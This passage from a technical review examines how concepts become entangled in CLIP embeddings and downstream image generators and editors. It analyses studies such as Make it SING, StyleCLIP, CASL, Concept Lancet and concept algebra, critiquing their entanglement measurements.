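An embedding can also change without affecting the output of a classifier that uses it. In *Make it SING*, Yadid, Levi and colleagues (2026) study such changes in ordinary image classifiers, using CLIP and an unCLIP decoder to describe them. They perturb the classifier's features, not CLIP's embeddings, so their results are more relevant to the method than to CLIP's geometry.

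The last layer of such a classifier multiplies a feature vector f by a matrix W to give one score, called a logit, per class. Adding any vector ν with Wν = 0 to f leaves the logits unchanged, because W(f + ν) = Wf. These vectors form the null space of W. ResNet50, one of the models tested, has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so its null space has at least 1,048 dimensions. Yadid and colleagues train a linear map from the classifier's features to CLIP image embeddings. They then perturb a feature vector, map it to a CLIP embedding and decode that into an image with Karlo, an openly available unCLIP model.

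The supplement to *Make it SING* compares three perturbations of equal length:

| Perturbation | Effect on the logits | Decoded picture |
|---|---|---|
| in the null space | almost none | class preserved |
| random | noticeable | more noticeable change |
| principal (along a direction that strongly affects the logits) | large | more noticeable change |

The null-space perturbation barely changes the logits by construction, so this result only confirms that the calculation works. The comparison also shows that the length of a step is a poor guide to its effect. But the pictures come from a single feature vector, drawn with four random seeds, and other null-space steps do change the class of object shown. In a further experiment, Yadid and colleagues moved sports-car features towards the caption "an image of a jellyfish" while staying in the null space. The decoded pictures shifted towards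 jellyfish, although the classifier's output stayed the same.

Yadid and colleagues describe such changes with two angles. The attribute score is how many degrees closer an edit brings the translated embedding to a caption. The image score is the angle between the translated embeddings before and after the edit. In the jellyfish experiment, every step had an image score of 40 degrees. The attribute score averaged 12.0 degrees for ResNet50 but only 5.0 for DinoViT, a vision transformer. They interpret this to mean that DinoViT is more resistant. Another possible explanation is the size of the null space. DinoViT has 1,024 features, so if W has full rank, its null space has only 24 dimensions, and few of them are likely to bring the embedding closer to the jellyfish caption.

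To show what the angles look like, the supplement gives five altered versions of one image:

| Version | Attribute score | Image score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58° | 4.0° |
| 2 | 3.80° | 10.8° |
| 3 | 4.70° | 23.0° |
| 4 | 9.48° | 29.0° |
| 5 | 11.29° | 36.2° |

According to the supplement, changes below about 3 degrees in the attribute score and 10 degrees in the image score are barely perceptible, while larger ones clearly alter features such as pose or shape. These thresholds are a rule of thumb, since they come from one example and one decoder. They still suggest that small off-target effects can go unseen, and that a picture with no visible side effects is therefore not evidence of separability. For instance, the corrected steering step in the earlier example, which turns an embedding by 7 degrees, might visibly change neither the target nor the other concepts.

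The translation adds its own error. Across 2,000 test images, the translated embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.895 with the true CLIP embeddings, an angle of about 27 degrees. Comparing two translated vectors probably cancels some of this error, but the pictures may still differ from what the classifier's features contain. Yadid and colleagues say that the pictures are only illustrations, and they base their numerical claims on logits and angles.

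### Pictures from edited text embeddings

Stable Diffusion takes CLIP's token embeddings as input, so researchers can change the picture by editing them, without an unCLIP decoder. The "green house" pictures mentioned earlier are the clearest example, because the same words and generator give different results.

To make pictures, *Linear Spaces of Meanings* applies the ideal-word procedure to all the token embeddings of a caption, joined into one long vector. The ordinary prompt "a photo of a green house" gives pictures influenced by "greenhouse", whereas the sum of ideal words gives green houses. Sums for other colours, and for bikes instead of houses, also gave the intended pictures. Trager and colleagues state that they did not select the images, but they do not report how often the method failed.

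The vectors up to "green" are the same in "a photo of a green house" and "a photo of a green car", because later words cannot affect them. The unwanted greenhouse sense can therefore come only from the vectors for "house" and the positions after it. Changing these vectors makes the generator draw green-coloured houses, so it can produce the right picture, and the entanglement in this case comes mainly from the text embedding.

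When a word has two unrelated meanings, an image generator may draw both. For "a bat and a baseball fly through the air", Stable Diffusion sometimes draws both the animal and a baseball bat. White and Cotterell (2022), in *Schrödinger's Bat*, propose that CLIP's vector for such a word is a sum of its meanings and that the generator draws all of them. A diffusion model doesn't have to choose one meaning, unlike a translation program, which has to pick one word for "bat".

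White and Cotterell first checked whether Stable Diffusion can draw two concepts from the sum of their encodings. They averaged the encodings of pairs of prompts such as "cat" and "tree" and generated 30 images for each of nine pairs. Both objects appeared in 41.5% of the images, only the first in 35.2%, only the second in 20% and neither in 3.3%. A sum can therefore produce both objects, but 41.5% is too high an estimate for pairs in general, because they included only pairs that had already produced both.

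Similar concepts blended when averaged. Averaging "cat" and "dog" gave a hybrid animal, and averaging "a completely black cat" and "a completely white cat" gave one cat with both colours. Averaging a red wall and a blue wall usually gave a wall of one colour, with the other colour on something else, such as a door. White and Cotterell suggest that similar concepts share part of the representation space. The generator could also be responsible, since each location in the picture receives a mixture of what the averaged tokens contain. At least for the cats, though, the generator is not needed to explain the blend, since the experiments in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* produced the same blend for dogs without generating images.

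To control the meaning of an ambiguous word, White and Cotterell wrote sets of three sentences, such as "a bat in a box", "a vampire bat in a cave" and "a baseball bat in a locker". They compared the vectors for "bat" to estimate a direction for each meaning. The edit changes only the ambiguous word's vector. It removes the components along both directions, then adds the direction for the wanted meaning, adjusted to be orthogonal to the unwanted one. Across 14 prompts with words such as "bass", "crane" and "seal", the edits made the intended meaning appear more often, even where the original prompt rarely produced it.

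The edit shows that these directions control what the generator draws. It is weaker evidence that the original vector was a sum of the two meanings, because adding a strong "animal" vector to an unrelated word might also produce an animal. White and Cotterell report that the vectors from ambiguous sentences usually had negative dot products with both directions, but we would expect positive values if each vector were simply a sum of the two meanings. The shared mean, which they did not subtract, might explain this. Applying the same edit to a word with one meaning would be a useful control.

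In an informal online experiment, a programmer generated pairs of prompts that differed only in the word "fat" or "thin", such as a painting of a fat dog and a painting of a thin dog, and averaged the differences between their pooled embeddings. Adding multiples of this vector to "a full-body picture of a woman" changed her weight as intended, but also changed her face and the background. The programmer concluded that the vector contained unrelated features.

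But the prompts in each pair had the same subject and medium, so the effects of subject and medium should largely cancel in the average. The pooled embedding affects the whole image, so the generator may change the face and background in response to almost any change to the embedding. Adding random vectors of the same length would test this. If they changed the background just as much, the cause would be the generator's sensitivity, not the "fat" direction.

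### How much entanglement the generator adds

In the examples so far, the greenhouse came from the text embedding, while the unCLIP decoder may have lost colours that the image embedding still encoded. A more systematic approach is to measure the same concepts at each stage between the prompt and the picture.

*CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg, 2025) used 1,000 nouns as prompts. People had rated each object from 1 to 5 on 229 attributes, such as whether it is dangerous or heavy. For each attribute, the researchers trained linear probes to predict the ratings from the output of CLIP's text encoder and from the bottleneck (the narrow middle layer) and output of Stable Diffusion's denoising network. The probes were most accurate at the final layer of CLIP. The paper concludes that CLIP supplies the meaning and that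 the diffusion process mainly turns it into an image.

To measure entanglement, they compared the probe weights for every pair of attributes. A pair counts as entangled if the cosine between the two sets of weights is further from zero than chance would explain. They applied the same test to the human ratings, since some attributes really do go together. The table gives the percentage of attribute pairs in each category.

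| Stage | Entangled only in the probes | Entangled only in the human ratings | Same result in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text encoder | 3.7 | 31.5 | 64.8 |
| bottleneck | 10.1 | 19.0 | 70.9 |
| denoising output | 20.2 | 4.0 | 75.8 |

The share of pairs entangled only in the probes rises more than fivefold from CLIP to the denoising output. Taken at face value, this means the generator adds a lot of entanglement.

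However, the test is stricter at the later stages. Braunstein and colleagues compress the data before training the probes, to about 120 numbers for CLIP, 600 to 1,100 for the bottleneck and 1,550 to 1,950 for the output. Cosines that arise by chance are smaller between longer lists of numbers, so the cut-off for a positive entanglement is roughly 0.15 for CLIP, 0.06 for the bottleneck and 0.04 for the output. Two attributes with a cosine of 0.1 would count as separate in CLIP and as entangled in both later stages. This could produce much of the trend in the table even if the generator added no entanglement. Comparing the stages with lists of equal length, or reporting the cosines themselves, would show whether the generator adds any.

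The accuracy result does not have this problem, but the lower accuracy on the denoising output may reflect a change of format rather than a loss of information, because a bear can appear anywhere in the picture and a linear probe may struggle to recognise it in different places. The prompts were also single nouns, so the study tests whether "dangerous" and "heavy" are separable as properties of a bear, not whether the generator can make a car red without changing the street. The study therefore gives some support to the view that attributes are more separable in CLIP than in Stable Diffusion's later stages, but it does not reliably estimate how much entanglement the generator adds.

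### Errors that come from the picture itself

The most obvious source of error is the random seed, which sets the starting noise. Two pictures drawn from the same embedding with different seeds can differ in pose, background and face, so a difference between two pictures may not come from the edit. The usual remedy is to use the same seed before and after the edit. Yadid and colleagues reuse the noise for both the decoder and the networks that enlarge the picture. But a result from one seed may not hold for others. In White and Cotterell's sums, a single image of "cat" plus "tree" could have contained both objects, either one or neither. A better design is to draw the original and the edited embedding with the same 30 seeds, for example, and count how often each concept appears.

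Counting also helps detect details that the decoder invents. Suppose 10% of the pictures from the original embedding show glasses, and 40% of those from the "old" version do. The increase is real, but the decoder may have added the glasses because many old people in its training images wore them, so researchers still need to probe the embeddings. Fine detail needs particular caution in the DALL·E 2 design, because the enlarging networks add that detail without access to the embedding.

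Researchers sometimes encode the decoded picture with CLIP again and compare the result with the original embedding. Encoding and decoding alone can cause a large shift. When Yu and colleagues passed 1,000 unedited MS-COCO images through six rounds of CLIP encoding and unCLIP decoding, the average cosine between the first and last embeddings was 0.59, an angle of about 54 degrees. That is at least 9 degrees per round on average, close to the threshold for a visible change in *Make it SING*. Pulling the embedding back towards the clusters of real embeddings before each decoding raised the cosine only to 0.67. An edited picture should therefore be compared with the unedited picture after the same round trip, not with the original photograph.

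An edited embedding may also be unlike those the decoder was trained on. Ramesh and colleagues tested an extreme case by passing caption embeddings directly to a decoder trained on image embeddings. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is better when lower, was 16.55, against 7.99 when a prior first converted the captions into image embeddings. The pictures were still reasonable, so a decoder can handle unfamiliar inputs, but with lower quality. Adding a text direction to an image embedding may also create an unfamiliar input. A strange object in the picture may then come from that input and not be a sign that two concepts share a direction.

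Using CLIP to judge the picture is circular. If CLIP associates old age with glasses, a vector built from CLIP may add glasses, and CLIP may then score the result as older because of them. CLIP also makes mistakes that people do not, as the labelled apple shows. It is better to have people or a separately trained model judge the picture. But a separate classifier is not sufficient on its own, because it may ignore the features that changed, like the classifiers that gave sports cars and jellyfish-like pictures the same scores.

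## Editing one attribute: what else changes

A text-driven image editor given a photograph and a request such as "grey hair" should ideally change only the hair. If the direction it uses for grey hair also encodes old age, wrinkles appear as well, and suppressing them usually weakens the edit. Most tests of this problem use faces, for which researchers have classifiers for many attributes. An edited picture depends on CLIP, the method used to find the direction, and the generator, so the most informative experiments change only one of the three.

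### StyleCLIP and its threshold

Patashnik, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *StyleCLIP*, built editors on StyleGAN, a GAN that draws realistic faces, cars and animals. Later editors mostly use diffusion models, but StyleCLIP's "global direction" method has a setting that trades side effects against strength. StyleGAN's output depends on a long list of numbers called style channels. For each request, the method works out how far to move each channel:

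1. Embed a description of the target and a neutral one, such as "a sports car" and "a car", each in 80 sentence templates. Average each set, subtract the neutral average from the target average, and scale the result to length one. Call it Δt.
2. Raise and lower one style channel c by five standard deviations and embed both pictures with CLIP. Their difference is Δi_c.
3. Average the dot product Δi_c · Δt over 100 such pairs. This is the channel's relevance, R_c.
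4. Move channel c in proportion to R_c if |R_c| is at least a threshold β, and leave it alone otherwise.

For the request "grey hair", a high β changed only the hair colour, while a low β also changed wrinkles and face shape. Suppose a hair-colour channel has a relevance of 0.20, a wrinkle channel 0.08 and a face-shape channel 0.05. At β = 0.1 only the hair colour changes, at 0.06 the wrinkles also change, and at 0.04 the face shape does too.

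The wrinkle channel passes a low threshold because adding wrinkles moves CLIP's image embedding towards "grey hair". This suggests that wrinkles and grey hair share a direction in CLIP, unless the channel also greys the hair. When the threshold β is zero, the edit roughly follows the path along which CLIP's score for grey hair rises fastest, so it includes everything that is associated with grey hair in CLIP.

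The threshold ignores a channel's side effects. A channel that strongly greys the hair and also strongly alters the background would pass any reasonable β. The method works because many style channels control little besides one attribute. The choice of generator coordinates also matters. Another StyleCLIP method trains a small network to learn the edit for one request in a different set of StyleGAN coordinates, called W+. For "without wrinkles", the global direction removed the wrinkles and kept most other features, while the network failed. Both used the same CLIP model and generator, and Patashnik and colleagues attribute the failure to W+ being more entangled. The evidence is a handful of pictures, but it suggests that CLIP is not the only source of side effects.

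A high threshold β discards channels that contribute to the target, so Patashnik and colleagues recommend a lower one for age, which combines grey hair, wrinkles and skin colour.

### The directional CLIP loss

Many editing methods use CLIP as a training signal instead of taking a direction from it. The simplest signal is the cosine distance in CLIP's space between the edited picture and the request. *StyleCLIP* trains its networks with this distance, plus penalties on the size of the edit and on changes to the person's identity. *StyleGAN-NADA* (2021), which moves a generator to a new domain described only in words, calls this distance the global loss and reports two problems with it. The generator finds adversarial solutions, which lower the loss without producing the intended picture, and the loss does nothing to keep the generator's pictures diverse.

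The directional loss compares changes instead:

L = 1 − (ΔI · ΔT) / (‖ΔI‖ ‖ΔT‖)

ΔI is the embedding of the edited image minus that of the original, and ΔT is the embedding of the target caption minus that of a source caption. The loss is 0 when ΔI and ΔT point in the same direction. Each difference is between two images or two captions, so the mean embedding of each modality cancels. The loss also discourages a generator from producing the same image for every input, because different originals would then have different ΔI, which cannot all be parallel to ΔT.

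The directional loss penalises some off-target changes but can reward others. Suppose ΔT is (1, 0). An edit that moves the image embedding by (1, 0.5) has a loss of 0.11, so training discourages the unrelated movement. Now suppose greying the hair moves the embedding by (0.8, −0.3) and adding wrinkles moves it by (0.4, 0.3). Grey hair alone has a loss of 0.06, but grey hair with wrinkles moves the embedding by (1.2, 0) and has a loss of 0, so training would add wrinkles. Such mismatches are likely, because text differences matched changes in image embeddings only roughly in experiments by Couairon and colleagues. The loss also does not limit the size of the edit, because it does not depend on the length of ΔI.

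CLIP's associations can also affect editors that do not use CLIP to steer an edit. *Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of editors that follow written instructions, describes a shift from GANs to diffusion models and then to systems that combine diffusion with language-model-style generation. Developers of such systems still use CLIP similarity to filter training examples, for example by checking that the picture changed in the direction the instruction implies. If wrinkles raise CLIP's score for "grey hair", such a filter could favour examples in which both hair colour and wrinkles change.

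### Co-occurrence as a cause

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Predict, Prevent, and Evaluate*, assume that attributes become entangled because they often occur together in real pictures. Their method uses this assumption to predict the side effects of a request:

1. A language model suggests facial attributes by filling in blanks in phrases such as "a face with … eyes".
2. CLIP ranks about 27,000 celebrity portraits by their similarity to the request. The method drops portraits that CLIP classifies as not matching and keeps up to 100 of the rest.
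3. The method looks for attributes that rank high among these portraits but not in the whole collection. A square face, for example, ranks high for almost any request and so does not count.
4. The ten highest-ranked attributes are the predicted side effects.

For "grey hair", the predictions included grey eyes and white skin, and for "blue eyes" they included wide eyes and makeup. Xu and colleagues then trained StyleCLIP's single-request networks with an additional entanglement loss,

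L_E = (1/N) · Σ (D(original, tₙ) − D(edited, tₙ))²

where D is the CLIP distance between a picture and a caption, and t₁ to t_N are the N = 10 predicted attributes. The table gives the change in CLIP distance for four requests and one predicted side effect of each. Each figure is a fraction of that attribute's range across the image collection.

| Request | Requested change: StyleCLIP | Requested change: with L_E | Side effect | Side effect: StyleCLIP | Side effect: with L_E |
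|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey hair | 0.49 | 0.35 | white skin | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| blue eyes | 0.49 | 0.25 | wide eyes | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| wrinkles | 0.37 | 0.13 | grey hair | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| earrings | 0.46 | 0.07 | makeup | 0.21 | 0.04 |

For grey hair, the loss removed most of the side effect and kept most of the edit. For earrings, it removed 84% of the edit, and makeup still changed about half as much as earrings did, the same ratio as without the loss. Xu and colleagues point out that users can increase the edit strength afterwards, but for earrings this would increase the makeup change in proportion.

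The results support the predictions better than they support the explanation. Grey eyes do not obviously accompany grey hair in photographs, but CLIP may score the two phrases similarly because they share a word. CLIP also selected the 100 portraits, so the list could reflect CLIP's associations instead of real frequencies. Counting attributes with human labels would show which it reflects. The table omits attributes that the method did not predict, so it cannot show whether predicted attributes change more than others. Some improvement was almost certain because the training loss minimises the same CLIP distances that the evaluation uses.

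Concepts that co-occur are also not necessarily entangled. Under the conditional-independence theorem, correlated concepts can still have separate vectors if each image determines the value of both. The generator can contribute to entanglement too, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot fully separate attributes that StyleGAN entangles.

### Off-target tables for edited pictures

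A fuller test applies several edits in turn and measures every attribute after each one, as the off-target table did for steered embeddings, but using pictures. In *Learn Once, Edit Anywhere*, Dalva, Yesiltepe and Yanardag (2024) learned a direction for Stable Diffusion from up to 1,000 pairs of pictures before and after an edit, most of them from StyleGAN. The direction replaces a text embedding, and each denoising step adds a multiple of its effect on the predicted noise. They applied four edits to 100 generated pictures and used CLIP to classify the results. The figures are changes, in percentage points, in the probability CLIP assigns to each attribute. "Race #1" is the paper's label for one racial category, and the gender edit makes faces more feminine.

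| Edit | Gender | Beard | Smile | Race #1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 94.7 | −19.8 | −4.3 | 2.0 |
| Beard | −0.05 | 28.3 | −8.1 | −2.6 |
| Smile | 11.8 | −7.2 | 41.2 | −20.4 |
| Race #1 | −12.1 | −3.5 | 15.8 | 53.6 |

Dalva and colleagues describe the effects on unrelated attributes as minimal. That fits the gender edit's effect on smiling, but the smile edit changed the race score half as much as it changed the smile score. The race edit made faces smile more, while the smile edit lowered the race score. A simple overlap between the two directions cannot explain this, because it would give both side effects the same sign, so the generator or CLIP's classification must also contribute.

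The link between gender and beard is also one-sided. Making a face more feminine lowered the beard score by 19.8 points, while adding a beard left the gender score almost unchanged. If beards were mostly added to faces that CLIP already classified as male, the gender score could not have shifted much further toward male.

CLIP helped to train these directions and also scored the results, so the table is not independent evidence. Dalva and colleagues also varied the training objective. One part pulls the direction towards CLIP's embedding of the edited pictures and away from the originals. The other rewards a direction that makes Stable Diffusion respond differently to the original and edited pictures. With the CLIP part alone, an edit for white hair also changed skin tone, and DINO similarity to the original fell from 0.891 to 0.832. The pairs and the generator were the same, so the extra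 side effects came from the training objective. Dalva and colleagues attribute them to CLIP's pooled embedding, which lacks spatial detail.

Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, edited activations in the narrow middle layer of a diffusion model trained on celebrity portraits without any text. To find an attribute's direction, they used a separate classifier to pick generated faces with and without the attribute, and took the difference between the two groups' mean activations. They then subtracted the direction's overlap with the other attributes' directions, a correction from Shen and colleagues. They used CLIP only to score the edited pictures. Each cell of the table gives the mean change in score before and after the correction, from ten runs of 100 pictures.

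| Edit | Smile | Glasses | Age | Gender | Hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 → 0.24 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.08 → 0.04 | 0.31 → 0.09 | 0.07 → 0.03 |
| Glasses | 0.48 → 0.22 | 0.32 → 0.38 | 0.68 → 0.13 | 0.66 → 0.07 | 0.14 → 0.36 |
| Age | 0.07 → 0.02 | 0.40 → 0.38 | 0.74 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.16 | 0.18 → 0.04 |
| Gender | 0.40 → 0.20 | 0.28 → 0.01 | 0.58 → 0.08 | 0.66 → 0.39 | 0.09 → 0.07 |
| Hat | 0.42 → 0.13 | 0.39 → 0.03 | 0.37 → 0.02 | 0.66 → 0.02 | 0.41 → 0.44 |

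Before the correction, adding glasses changed age and gender about twice as much as it changed glasses. On average, the correction cut off-target effects by two thirds and intended effects by only 15%. Much of the entanglement therefore came from uncorrected directions in a generator that had never received a CLIP embedding.

Two patterns limit this conclusion. Four uncorrected edits changed gender by exactly 0.66, which suggests that the gender score had reached its maximum and that the original entanglement with gender may have been larger than the table shows. The correction also failed for some pairs of attributes. After it was applied, editing age still changed glasses by 0.38, and editing glasses changed hats by 0.36, up from 0.14 and almost as much as it changed glasses. Making two directions orthogonal in the generator's activations does not ensure that the two attributes stay separate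 in the images or in CLIP's scores for them.

### One number for precision

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, condense such a table into a single figure, the Editing Precision Ratio:

EPR = Δ_target / (Δ_non-target + ε)

Δ_target is the average absolute change in a classifier's score for the requested attribute, Δ_non-target is the average absolute change across all the other attributes, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An EPR of 1 means the other attributes changed, on average, as much as the target.

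CASL trains a sparse autoencoder on activations inside a diffusion model and uses a CLIP-based loss to learn which features matter for a concept. The tests edited only the most relevant feature, on 32 portraits per attribute. In the table, "no edit" means the portrait went through only the editor's inversion and reconstruction.

| Attribute | No edit | Best earlier method | CASL |
|---|---|---|---|
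| smiling | 0.68 | 3.36 | 4.47 |
| big nose | 0.21 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| young | 0.77 | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| beard | 0.76 | 2.06 | 2.16 |
| blond hair | 0.11 | 1.30 | 1.39 |

CASL scored highest for every attribute, but its lead is small except for smiling. The standard deviations range from about 0.6 to 2.3, so with 32 portraits the smaller differences could easily be chance. The scores also vary far more between attributes than between the better methods. Even CASL's big-nose edit changed the other attributes, on average, almost as much as the nose, while its smile edit changed them much less relative to the smile.

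The "no edit" column controls for changes caused by redrawing alone. The EPR can still hide a serious side effect because its denominator is an average. If the target and one of ten other attributes both change by 2 and the remaining nine change by 0.1, the EPR is 6.9, which looks excellent. The ratio should therefore be reported with the full table.

CASL's other results show a trade-off like that of StyleCLIP's threshold. The EPR for smiling stayed stable as edit strength increased when the edit used one feature, but fell when it used several. A classifier that used only the top feature recognised smiles 67.1% of the time, while one that used the top 16 reached 99.3%. Information about smiling is spread over many features, and the one that gives the cleanest edit captures only part of it.

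### When a side effect belongs to the concept

These studies count side effects differently, so the same edited image could pass one test and fail another. The EPR penalises a change in any other attribute, and Xu and colleagues' loss is designed to prevent changes in everything that tends to accompany the requested edit. Dalva and colleagues, however, call the loss of a beard after a feminising edit semantically expected.

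Some requests imply other changes. A face can't look older unless its skin, hair or shape changes. But a young person can have grey hair, so adding wrinkles when the request is "grey hair" is an error. Adding glasses when the request is "old" is also an error, since many old people don't wear them.

Gender and beard are a harder case. A clean-shaven man and a woman differ in other visible ways, so an edit can change gender without changing facial hair. But most people who ask to turn a bearded man into a woman would expect the beard to disappear, although a bearded woman also satisfies the request. Such cases could account for the entire 19.8-point drop in the beard score.

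Whether correlated attributes should change also depends on the task. In the earlier example of 100 portraits, 80% of the old people and 20% of the young people wear glasses. A model generating new portraits of old people could reasonably give glasses to 80% of them. But if the task is to age a young woman without glasses in an existing portrait, the model should not add any, because she remains the same person.

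It would help if researchers decided before an experiment which changes are requested, which are acceptable and which are errors. By that standard, the clearest error in Dalva and colleagues' table is the 20.4-point drop in the race score after the smile edit, even though the beard score dropped just as much after the gender edit.

### Estimating how strong an edit should be

Some side effects come from using the same strength for every photograph. Luo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Lancet*, estimate how much of a concept each image's representation contains and set the strength accordingly. They do this either in the text embeddings of a diffusion-based editor or in its noise predictions:

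1. A vision-language model lists the concepts relevant to the photograph and the request, such as "cat", "grass" and "sitting".
2. A language model writes about 30 short descriptions of each concept. The average of their embeddings becomes the concept's vector, and the vectors form the columns of a matrix D.
3. The method finds weights w that minimise ‖v − Dw‖² + λ‖w‖₁, where v is the original representation and the second term pushes most weights to zero. The part that the concepts do not explain is the residual, r = v − Dw.
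4. To turn the cat into a dog, the method replaces the "cat" column of D with the "dog" vector, keeps the weights, and adds r back.

Written out, the edit is

v′ = v + w_cat · (d_dog − d_cat)

This is ordinary steering with a strength equal to the estimated amount of "cat". In one test, the method set the strength to 0.586 to make an apple green and 0.695 for a rose. At 0.9 the apple had a brown patch, and at 1.5 it was a corrupted object.

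The list of concepts must include those that overlap with the one being edited. Take the earlier directions (1, 0) for "old" and (0.6, 0.8) for "glasses", and an embedding (1.6, 0.8) that contains one unit of each. Without the penalty term, a list with both concepts gives "old" a weight of 1, but a list without "glasses" gives it 1.6, so replacing "old" with "young" would overshoot by 60%. Consistent with this, increasing the list from 5 to 30 concepts in one editor, P2P-Zero, lowered LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference from the original, from 135.6 to 72.9.

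Luo and colleagues compared their method with plain vector addition on PIE-Bench, a collection of editing tasks. They measured background change as the LPIPS difference outside the edited region, multiplied by 1,000. They measured the match to the requested text as the CLIP similarity between that text and the edited region, multiplied by 100.

| Editor | Method | Background change (lower is better) | Match with request (higher is better) |
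|---|---|---|---|
| P2P-Zero | vector addition | 142.4 | 20.81 |
| P2P-Zero | Concept Lancet, text embeddings | 68.4 | 21.13 |
| InfEdit | vector addition | 56.7 | 22.04 |
| InfEdit | Concept Lancet, text embeddings | 55.1 | 22.12 |
| InfEdit | Concept Lancet, noise predictions | 53.0 | 22.45 |

In P2P-Zero, the method halved the change to the background without weakening the edit. Much of the earlier damage therefore did not come from unavoidable overlap between concepts. In InfEdit, plain addition already preserved the background well, so the method had little room to improve. The method supplies new concept vectors as well as the edit strength, so the new vectors may explain part of the improvement.

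The estimate sets only the length of the step, not its direction, so if the difference between the vectors for "old" and "young" also encodes glasses, the edit still adds glasses in proportion to its strength.

### Editing the score instead of the embedding

Another response is to leave the embedding alone and edit what the generator computes from it. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, work with the score of a diffusion model,

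s[x](y) = ∇_y log p(y | x)

where y is the unfinished picture and x the prompt. The score is the direction in which to change the picture to make it more probable given the prompt. The denoising network's noise prediction is an estimate of it, up to a scale factor.

To change the sex of a person in a picture, the method computes the scores for "a man" and "a woman" at the current step. Their difference spans the sex subspace, and the edited score is

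s_edit = (I − P) · s[original prompt] + P · s[new prompt]

where P projects onto that subspace. A concept with L values needs at most L − 1 such differences. Suppose that the score has two coordinates, the first of which is sex, and that the original and new prompts have scores (2, 1) and (−1, 3). The edited score is (−1, 1), which takes only the first coordinate from the new prompt. Adding the two scores, as an older method called concept composition does, would give (1, 4) and change the second coordinate too.

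Because the method recomputes the subspace for each partially denoised image, it does not need one direction that fits every image. But it must run the denoising network on several prompts at each step.

The method assumes causal separability, meaning that the picture can be split into a part that depends only on the concept to be edited, a part that depends only on the other concept, and a remainder that depends on neither. The probability of the picture is then a product with one factor per concept. As in the conditional-independence theorem, the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the score (the gradient of the log probability) has one term per concept.

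Sex and species violate the assumption that two concepts affect an image separately. Male deer have antlers and men do not, so no part of a picture shows sex independently of species. When Wang and colleagues tried to edit the two concepts separately, the method failed. A better vector could not fix this, because what "male" looks like depends on the animal.

Concept algebra did well where the assumption is plausible. Ten people compared pictures for 49 unusual combinations of content and style, such as a nuclear power plant in a Baroque painting. They preferred concept algebra 47.6% of the time, concept composition 16.4% and an ordinary prompt 16.2%, and rejected all three in 19.8% of cases. These judgements do not depend on CLIP's score, but they concern the whole system and do not show that style and content are separable in CLIP's text embeddings.

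### A test with food

Faces and painting styles are easier cases because one subject usually fills the picture or the edit covers all of it. In *Understanding the Limitations of Diffusion Concept Algebra Through Food*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024) tried to change a dish's cuisine while keeping its ingredients. They projected the model's outputs for many prompts onto the cuisine subspace and checked whether outputs for the same cuisine lay close together.

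Zeng and colleagues used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when groups are compact and far apart. They computed it before and after normalising each ingredient's outputs by that ingredient's mean and variance. A large rise means that ingredients had been shifting the outputs inside the cuisine subspace, which they interpret as poor separability.

| Test | Before normalising | After normalising |
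|---|---|---|
| prompts of the form "[ingredient] in [region] cuisine" | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| prompts of the form "food in [region] cuisine made with [ingredient]" | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| foods with strong regional ties, turning bread into Japanese cuisine | −0.17 | 0.54 |
| cooking techniques, with raw chicken | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Rewording the prompts nearly removed the influence of the ingredients, although the concepts and the generator stayed the same. Much of the apparent entanglement in the first row therefore came from the prompts that defined the subspace, as with Ekin and Gandelsman's age direction. Cooking techniques scored low because the model's outputs for raw, steamed and fried food hardly differed in this subspace, so there was little to edit.

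Two concepts can show a large rise after normalising without interacting. If bread shifts every cuisine by the same amount, the concepts are still additive, and their directions only overlap. But concept algebra replaces everything inside the cuisine subspace, including the part that came from bread, so the edit removes some of the information about bread. Adding only the difference between two cuisines, computed with the same ingredient, would avoid this loss, but it would not help when concepts interact, as deer and antlers do.

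The scores alone would not show some faults in the pictures. Turning bread into Japanese cuisine produced sushi with a bread-like top, and a sandwich became sushi on a plate of bread. Requests for boiled or poached food often changed the surroundings instead of the food, and those for Asian cuisine added chopsticks and small side dishes. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the model's final outputs emphasise texture over meaning, and that using a single prompt per region ties Japanese cuisine to sushi. The chopsticks are an off-target effect if the user wanted the same meal cooked differently, but a user who asked for a typical Japanese table might welcome them.

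## Editing several objects, and editors that use other text encoders

When a request names several objects, an attribute meant for one object can spread to another object or region, which is called attribute leakage. For example, if someone asks an editor to turn a yellow pepper into a red pumpkin and a red pepper into a golden apple, the apple may look partly like a pumpkin. CLIP's text encoder may be one cause, because it mixes information from the words of a caption before the image generator receives it.

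### How the text encoder mixes words

CLIP's text encoder works with 77 positions. For the caption "a red diamond and a golden apple", the start marker and seven words fill eight of them, and EOS tokens fill the other 69. Each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so the vector for "diamond" can contain "red" but nothing about gold or apples, while the vector for "apple" can also contain "red" and "diamond". Among the word vectors, leakage can therefore run only from earlier objects to later ones. The EOS vectors come after all the words, so they can also carry "golden" to the diamond.

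Language models usually ignore padding, but CLIP's text encoder has no mask to exclude it. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that the padded positions therefore contain information about the caption. The amount varies between positions. *STEDiff* (2026) compares the first EOS vector with the later ones and finds that their similarity falls much faster for complex captions than for simple ones.

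The first EOS vector alone is almost enough to produce the right picture. *Padding Tone* (2025) kept only this vector and replaced all the others with vectors from an empty prompt. The average CLIP similarity between picture and prompt fell from 0.34 to 0.30 in SDXL and from 0.33 to 0.31 in Stable Diffusion 2.

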